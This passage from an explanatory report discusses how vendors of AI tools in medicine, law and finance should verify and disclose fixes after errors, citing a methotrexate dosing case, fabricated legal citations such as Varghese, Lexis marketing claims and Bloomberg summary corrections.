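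Restoring the assistant requires more evidence than suspending it. The vendor would need to rerun the methotrexate question about 300 times without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. It should also test the assistant on other drugs that patients take weekly and repeat its full set of test cases, in case the fix caused other errors. The hospital should see these results before it lets doctors use the assistant for dosing questions again.

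### Corrections by legal and financial vendors

Fining a lawyer for a fabricated citation does not change the research tool. Thomson Reuters, which sells CoCounsel, was not a party to *United States v. Farris*, the case of the faulty CoCounsel brief, so any correction to the tool was up to the company.

Vendors have sometimes responded to criticism by changing or clarifying their claims about a product. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* reports that Lexis once advertised its legal AI as "hallucination-free". A party who had used it quoted this claim to a US court, and the lawyer was later fined $3,500. Lexis has since spoken of reducing hallucinations, as when it introduced its Protégé assistant in January 2025. The new wording is more honest and may make lawyers check more carefully, but it doesn't show that the tool makes fewer errors.

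In 2024, Thomson Reuters responded to Magesh and colleagues' findings by objecting to how they had tested Ask Practical Law AI. The company said in a statement, which infoDOCKET reproduced, that the researchers had used the product to research primary law, such as cases and statutes, which was not its intended purpose. The objection may have been fair, but if lawyers make the same mistake, the vendor could have the software decline such questions or direct users to a suitable product.

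Errors can also enter the databases behind these tools. Judge Castel attached the invented *Varghese* opinion to his ruling in *Mata* with a do-not-cite watermark, and Lexis displayed the opinion. The UNC Law Library article recounts an email sent to contacts at the legal databases the next morning. A vendor would need to act on such a warning, because a research tool that retrieved the text without the watermark could present *Varghese* as a real case.

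In finance, Bloomberg corrected the published text of its AI-written summaries, but those corrections don't show whether the system stopped making the same mistakes. To show that, a vendor would have to publish the reported error, the change it made to the system, and the results of the same test before and after the change. European regulators already publish medical device manufacturers' field safety notices, which describe corrective actions and could serve as a template for legal and financial software.
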